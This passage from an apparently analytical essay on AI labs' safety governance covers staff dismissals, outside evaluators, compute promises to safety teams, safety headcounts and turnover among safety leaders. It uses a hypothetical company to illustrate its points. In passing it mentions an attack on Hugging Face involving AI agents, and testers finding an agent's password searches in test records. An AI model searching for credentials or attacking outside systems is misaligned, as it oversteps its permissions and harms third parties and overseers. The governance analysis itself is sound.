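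These accounts can't establish why OpenAI dismissed the three, because both sides have an interest in their own version and METR, which presumably knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment. They also reveal little about whether OpenAI's managers pass warnings upward. The three suspect that the company punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outsiders, but the specific disputes are about information that Korbak and Balesni shared outside the company and an email that Wang opened, not about a warning that a manager blocked.

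The case is more informative about approval. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it. If a manager had signed a list of what Korbak and Balesni could share and with whom, that list would now support either their account or OpenAI's. A conversation with a manager leaves no such evidence. Anyone whose job includes talking to outsiders should get the limits in writing before the first meeting.

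Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him of his dismissal in person and that the company put nothing in writing. If so, a leader to whom safety staff would normally take their concerns also delivered the dismissal, so colleagues who disagreed with it would need to go to someone else. The letter to the oversight bodies was an attempt to do that, but the people who wrote it had already lost their jobs.

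Their warning that colleagues had become afraid to speak is difficult to check from outside, but fear would weaken every internal route, because each one starts with an employee willing to use it. If fear reduced the chance that Dunmore's tester speaks up from 0.9 to 0.6, the chance that her concern got through by either of two independent routes would fall from 0.63 to 0.42, which would cancel most of the benefit of the second route.

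### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency and spent three and a half years at the company, explained his resignation in an October 3 essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models, so he knew the official route unusually well. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that TechCrunch hadn't reported any connection between his departure and the dismissals.

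Robinson argued that OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method that "guarantees periodic failures". As models become more capable, those failures grow. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where layers of protection keep a single mistake from causing a disaster. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

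In these reports, Robinson criticizes the company's pace and methods but praises his former colleagues' intentions. His complaint suggests a gap in a route that handles one release at a time, though it doesn't show that anyone suppressed a finding. Dunmore's chief executive could receive every concern promptly and have a defensible reason for each of 12 launches, while the company still moved too fast to understand its own models. OpenAI's SAG can recommend longer-term changes, but no listed event requires it to. Dunmore could add an event that does, such as three launches in a row in which the chief executive accepted a risk the testers wanted to reduce.

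### Evaluators from outside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI now also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, including METR.

If Dunmore had two such evaluators, they might find the password searches in the test records, or the tester could tell them over lunch. The evaluators would not report to any of the tester's four managers, so they could ask the safety head for an explanation and, if Dunmore did nothing, publish what they had found. Managers would therefore have a reason to deal with the searches before the evaluators published.

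There is already some evidence that outsiders can bring out information this way. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Their report revealed more about the scale of the attack and the agents' behavior, according to NPR, though the investigators called their work brief.

Evaluators can't stop a launch, and their reports may come out after it. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, much as OpenAI can with its assessors. Six people can't follow everything at a company of Anthropic's size. The company decides whether to continue the arrangement, so executives may have a say in whether an evaluator who criticized them comes back. This makes the route less independent than it looks, but still more independent than one through managers.

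Employees also have to feel safe using it. OpenAI's program has protocols for discussions with employees and for settling disputes, and both are necessary. But Korbak says he lost his job over how he communicated with METR, and his former colleagues will probably remember that when an assessor asks them a question. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Anthropic's staff need the same clarity, and a list of what they may show an evaluator without asking a manager would be a good start.

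## Protecting the budget, the computing power and the post

A company can weaken a safety team without closing it or rejecting any of its findings. If an executive moves the team's engineers to a product or gives its computing chips to a training run, the team will have fewer findings to report. Replacing the team's leader every few months has a similar effect, because each new leader has to learn the job and win colleagues' trust.

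### Who can take resources from a safety team

Suppose Dunmore has 100 units of computing power and its budget gives the safety team 20 of them. If the safety head reports to the research chief, he can move her engineers and 10 of her units to a training project in one afternoon, without anyone's agreement and without telling anyone outside the division. If she reports to the chief executive, the research chief has to ask the chief executive first. She can argue against the transfer, but it will go ahead if the chief executive prefers the training project.

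When a safety head reports to a head of product or a general counsel, that executive can protect her staff fairly well, since their salaries come out of his budget. He can do less to protect her computing power, because the research chief or the head of infrastructure usually allocates it, and several executives are asking for more. If the safety head has a functional line to the board, a committee approves her budget and no executive can openly cut it. But that budget may cover only salaries and outside contracts, in which case the board line doesn't protect her computing power.

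A safety team can receive less computing power than its approved budget because software queues a company's computing jobs and runs some before others. Suppose the safety team at Dunmore has a budget of 20 units, but a training run has priority and leaves the team only 5 units for 12 days of a 30-day month. If the team gets its full 20 units on the other 18 days, its average for the month is 14 units, which is 30% below its budget.

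### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

OpenAI made the best-known promise to protect a safety team's computing power. On July 5, 2023, it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team had four years to find a way to control AI much more intelligent than people. It planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then scale up that researcher's work with "vast amounts of compute", so a shortage of chips would threaten the plan.

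OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two versions of the promise. In the first, OpenAI dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which seems to give the computing power to the new team. In the second, it dedicates the same 20% "over the next four years" to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment and says it expects many teams to contribute, so it could perhaps count computing power that other teams used on the problem. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

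Drawing on interviews with about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that amount. Researchers who needed more between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of its computing budget could ask for "flex" compute, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

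McGrew and Murati were also responsible for the research and products that competed for the same chips. They may have had good reasons for particular refusals, since other teams at OpenAI presumably wanted more computing power too. But a promise that executives can reconsider every quarter leaves a team in much the same position as having no promise.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that for several months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the people Kahn interviewed supported this account and said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. One source said the shortages had existed from the beginning, which would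 mean that even Sutskever's influence as a co-founder hadn't been enough to prevent them.

These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike made his complaint under his own name, and later reporting supports it. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker found that the team got only around 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike that safety required "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theories for controlling future ones. That is a defensible research strategy, but OpenAI had promised the chips for a different one. By then the company had dissolved the team and was moving its remaining 25 or so members to other work. The team had published some research, including experiments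 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but according to one source the shortage of computing power had prevented more ambitious projects.

### What 20% of a growing fleet means

A promise of 20% of computing power can mean very different amounts if the company is buying chips quickly. Suppose a company called Dunmore makes this promise when its fleet has 100 units. It runs 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 350 in the third and 500 in the fourth. One unit running for a year supplies one unit-year of computing power, so the fleet supplies 1,150 unit-years over the four years.

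| What Dunmore promises | Units when the fleet has 500 | Share of the 500 | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the current fleet | 100 | 20% | 230 unit-years |
| A fixed reservation of 20 units | 20 | 4% | 80 unit-years |
| 20 unit-years, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 1% | 20 unit-years |

A headline could describe all three promises as "20% for safety", even though the most generous is worth more than eleven times as much as the least generous.

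OpenAI's promise covered only the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023. The wording doesn't settle whether the team would get 20% of that power each year or 20% in total over four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or perhaps 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If most of it was due in the fourth year, nobody could have proved that OpenAI had broken its promise until July 2027, more than three years after it dissolved the team.

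The New Yorker's figure doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its promise either. If the fleet had grown to two and a half times its size at the time of the promise, 2% of it would equal 5% of the original fleet, which is what the 5%-a-year reading required. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's fleet grew that much in ten months. It is fair to conclude that the team got far less than the announcement led people to expect, but harder to prove that OpenAI broke the narrowest version of its promise.

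Fixed reservations now lose their value very quickly. In *Leading AI companies*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Suppose a company fixed its safety budget at a dollar amount equal to 20% of its current spending on computing power. Even if nobody cut the budget, its share would fall to about 7% after one year and 2% after two at OpenAI's growth rate. At Anthropic's rate, it would fall to 5% after one year and just over 1% after two.

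A useful promise has to name the team, the period and the total that the share is a percentage of. Dunmore could write, "Each month, the safety team may use at least 10% of the computing operations that all our chips can perform." Counting operations instead of chips would prevent the company from meeting its target with old hardware. Any employee with access to the usage records could then check the promise in a few minutes.

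### Comparing five protections

A company can protect a safety budget in at least five ways. Each prevents a different kind of loss, and a sufficiently determined executive can get around any of them.

| Protection | What Dunmore's rule might say | Loss it prevents | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Safety gets 10% of all computing power | A falling share as the company grows | Counting ordinary product work as safety |
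| Floor | Safety never gets less than 20 units | A sudden large cut | Keeping to the floor while the fleet grows fivefold |
| Board approval of cuts | The safety committee must agree to any cut above 10% | A transfer that directors don't hear about | Making several cuts of 9% |
| Separate computing queue | Only safety staff can schedule jobs on these 20 units | Interruptions by training runs | Filling the queue with tests for the next launch |
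| Published spending | Dunmore reports safety staff and computing power every year | A decline that outsiders can't see | Using a very broad definition of safety |

A fixed share is the only one of the five that makes the budget grow with the company, but it can give a team more than it can use. Ten researchers might struggle to use 100 units. When the research chief points out that 60 are idle, the chief executive will be tempted to abolish the rule, so a smaller share that the team uses fully is easier to defend.

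A separate queue matters most from day to day, because a share or a floor helps little if other jobs always run first. But a separate queue can waste chips. If the safety team uses its 20 units 70% of the time, an average of 6 are idle. Dunmore could lend these to other teams if their jobs stop within an hour of safety staff asking for the chips back.

Board approval is better suited to large and lasting changes, since a committee that meets every quarter can't rule on every computing job. The rule should apply to the total cut over a year, so that a series of small cuts can't avoid a vote. It should cover a fall in the team's share of computing power as well as in its number of units. Otherwise the directors would never vote on a case like Dunmore's 20 units in a fleet of 500.

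Publishing safety spending makes a cut embarrassing, though it doesn't prevent one, provided that outsiders know what the company counts. In answering a survey about its plans for keeping advanced AI safe, OpenAI mentioned its nonprofit parent's $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience". Such grants may do a great deal of good, but they don't necessarily give a tester inside OpenAI more chips, so a company that publishes its safety spending should list them separately.

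Where a company publishes its promise affects whether anyone can enforce it. OpenAI made its 2023 promise in an announcement on its website. If it put the same promise in its safety framework today, breaking it could bring a penalty of up to $1 million under California's SB 53. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, or $1 million roughly every ten minutes, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry the company more than the penalty.

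### How many people and chips work on safety in 2026

Companies publish very little about how much they devote to safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked them how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+", but it described their work as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI instead listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two. xAI didn't answer the survey, and the institute's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

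The most widely quoted estimate of how many people work on AI safety comes from Olson's (2026) newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Olson wrote that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the underlying estimate rough. A secondary summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, puts the number at about 373 out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which would leave about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

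These numbers show that xAI had far fewer safety staff than OpenAI, but they can't be used to rank companies that are closer together. Mentat notes that neither the counting method nor the definition of a safety role is public. The definition can make a large difference. Suppose Dunmore employs 2,000 people, including 10 alignment researchers, 15 testers, 25 safeguards engineers, 60 trust and safety staff and 40 security staff. Safety staff make up 1.25% of the company if only the first two groups count and 7.5% if all five do.

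The 200 also isn't comparable with older figures for OpenAI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence fell from about 30 to 16 during 2024. The difference between 16 and 200 a year and a half later probably doesn't reflect growth alone, because Kokotajlo was counting people who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, and the later figure almost certainly covers more kinds of work.

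A safety team's share of the company can also fall while its headcount stays the same. Mentat mentions a report, published three days after Olson's column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce during 2026. If its safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall by almost half, and each of them might have more models to test.

Estimates of computing power are even less informative, because they cover whole companies and don't separate out safety. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had computing power equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. That range is so wide that even a leak of safety's allocation would leave its share uncertain. An allocation equivalent to 20,000 H100s, for example, could be anything from 0.8% to 2% of the total.

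OpenAI has described its allocation of computing power only in general terms. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, people familiar with the company said researchers increasingly had to compete for computing credits and executives' approval. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that foundational research still received most of the company's computing power. Foundational research may include safety research, but it may also be mainly work on making models more capable. A director who wants to know how much safety work receives should ask for the hours of computing power the safety teams used last quarter, divided between long-term research and tests for launches.

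### OpenAI's heads of Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team has had three publicly named heads since late 2023. None of them lasted a year.

| Head of Preparedness | Period | Superior | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | Late 2023 to July 2024 | Not public | OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Not public | He said he wanted to return to hands-on work |
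| Nobody publicly named | About March 2025 to February 2026 | | OpenAI had spread the work across several teams |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to about July 2026 | Probably Johannes Heidecke, then Saachi Jain | He moved to narrower work on self-improving AI around the time of a reorganization |
| Nobody publicly named | From about August 2026 | | The leaders of three risk areas report to Jain |

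OpenAI told staff that Mądry would have a "bigger role within the research organization". But a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job seemed much less prominent than the old one. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If that is even roughly true, his transfer weakened safety work even though the team continued under someone else.

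By contrast, there is no public sign that anyone pushed Candela out. He announced that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team, eleven years after he last contributed code, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela was excited about his new work. But OpenAI then went about ten months without a publicly named head of Preparedness, longer than either of the first two heads had served.

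OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness in December 2025. The listing placed the job in Safety Systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), so the new head probably reported to Heidecke. Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment on February 3, 2026, and wrote that OpenAI would soon be working with "extremely powerful models", according to VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness*. OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness when Heidecke left in July, as Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted. By mid-August, during the dispute over whether the team still existed, Scandinaro had moved to other work.

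The three heads served about seven months on average. A head who needs two months to learn the job and starts a year-long study in the third month will probably leave before it finishes. The next head may have good reasons to prefer a different study, and the staff will learn to propose short ones.

### Joshua Achiam's move to chief futurist

A company can also end a safety leader's role by giving him a grander title. Joshua Achiam led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team from September 2024. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

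The loss to safety is hard to judge. The Next Web called the team the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer described its job as promoting OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, which doesn't sound like testing models or doing technical alignment research. Achiam may also be more useful in his new role. However, a title alone doesn't give its holder staff or a say in launch decisions, so a director should ask whether the new post comes with either.

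OpenAI has often dissolved a team when its leader left, as it did with Superalignment. After Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024, it also dissolved the team he led, which advised on the company's readiness for artificial general intelligence. If a team is likely to end when its leader leaves, protecting the leader also protects everyone on the team. It would be better to protect the team's mandate separately, so that the leader could leave without putting colleagues' work at risk.

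### Rules on appointment, pay and removal

No public rule gave anyone outside OpenAI's management a say in these changes. The standard protection for internal auditors requires the board to authorize the appointment and removal of their head. It would have applied differently to each case.

It would have achieved little for Mądry at the time. The board's Safety and Security Committee could still only make recommendations, and both Altman and Mądry sat on it. The committee was also in the middle of its first review of the company's safety processes. An independent committee could have asked Mądry in private whether he wanted to move, and asked Altman why the work on reasoning couldn't wait until the review was over.

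The committee was independent by the time Scandinaro moved, so its consent would have meant more. It could have withheld consent until someone had the job of comparing the three areas of risk.

OpenAI needed a rule on vacancies, since Candela apparently left by choice and a rule on removal wouldn't have helped. Dunmore could require the chief executive to name an acting head within two weeks and a permanent one within four months, and to explain any delay to the committee. An acting head should have the same access to models and directors as a permanent one. Otherwise, the company would have a reason to leave the post empty.

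Achiam's move shows why the rule has to define removal broadly. If it covers only dismissal, an executive can get around it by promoting the safety head to a job with no staff. Dunmore could count as removal any change that takes away the safety head's mandate, most of her team or her access to the committee, whatever her new title.

The safety leader's pay needs separate protection. OpenAI's offer for the Preparedness job drew attention because it was unusually high. A large salary can attract a strong candidate, but it also gives her more to lose by annoying the person who sets it. Dunmore's committee could approve her salary and bonus and make sure neither depends on launch dates. If much of her pay is in shares, she may still have a financial interest in the launch.

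The rules should also protect shares the safety head has already earned. In 2024, Kahn reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements under which the company could take back their vested shares if they criticized it. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its exit documents. Even an unused provision could keep a former safety head silent about why she left. The board and the public would then lose one of their best sources on how the company treated her.

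### The case for letting executives reorganize

Executives have reasonable objections to these rules. The most serious risks from AI can change within a year, so a team suited to one set of dangers may not suit the next. Suppose Dunmore guarantees the head of a persuasion team a three-year term, and eight months later its models become able to break into computers. The company needs her engineers on the new problem that week, and waiting two months for a committee to meet would only delay the transfer. A protected post can also keep a poor leader in place.

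Separating safety researchers from everyone else may not be good for their work. After OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and moved its researchers into the wider research division, Holmes suggested in a column for The Information that this could be better than keeping them "cloistered" (*Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*). Holmes also accepted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Kokotajlo, one of those critics, told Goldman that some of the people who stayed had been able to continue similar work in their new teams.

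The departures that year weaken the argument for moving safety researchers closer to model development, but they don't refute it. Several Superalignment researchers left OpenAI, and Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company focused more on products. Some would probably have left anyway after their leaders resigned. But if such a move causes half of the researchers to leave, the company gains little from it.

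A company can allow quick reorganizations and still protect safety work. In an emergency, Dunmore could let the chief executive move staff immediately, with the transfer ending after 60 days unless the committee extends it. In a permanent reorganization, the chief executive could choose the teams and their leaders as long as safety work kept at least the same total staff time and computing power for a year. Under that rule, OpenAI could have moved the Superalignment researchers into other teams in 2024, but it would have had to let them keep their computing power.
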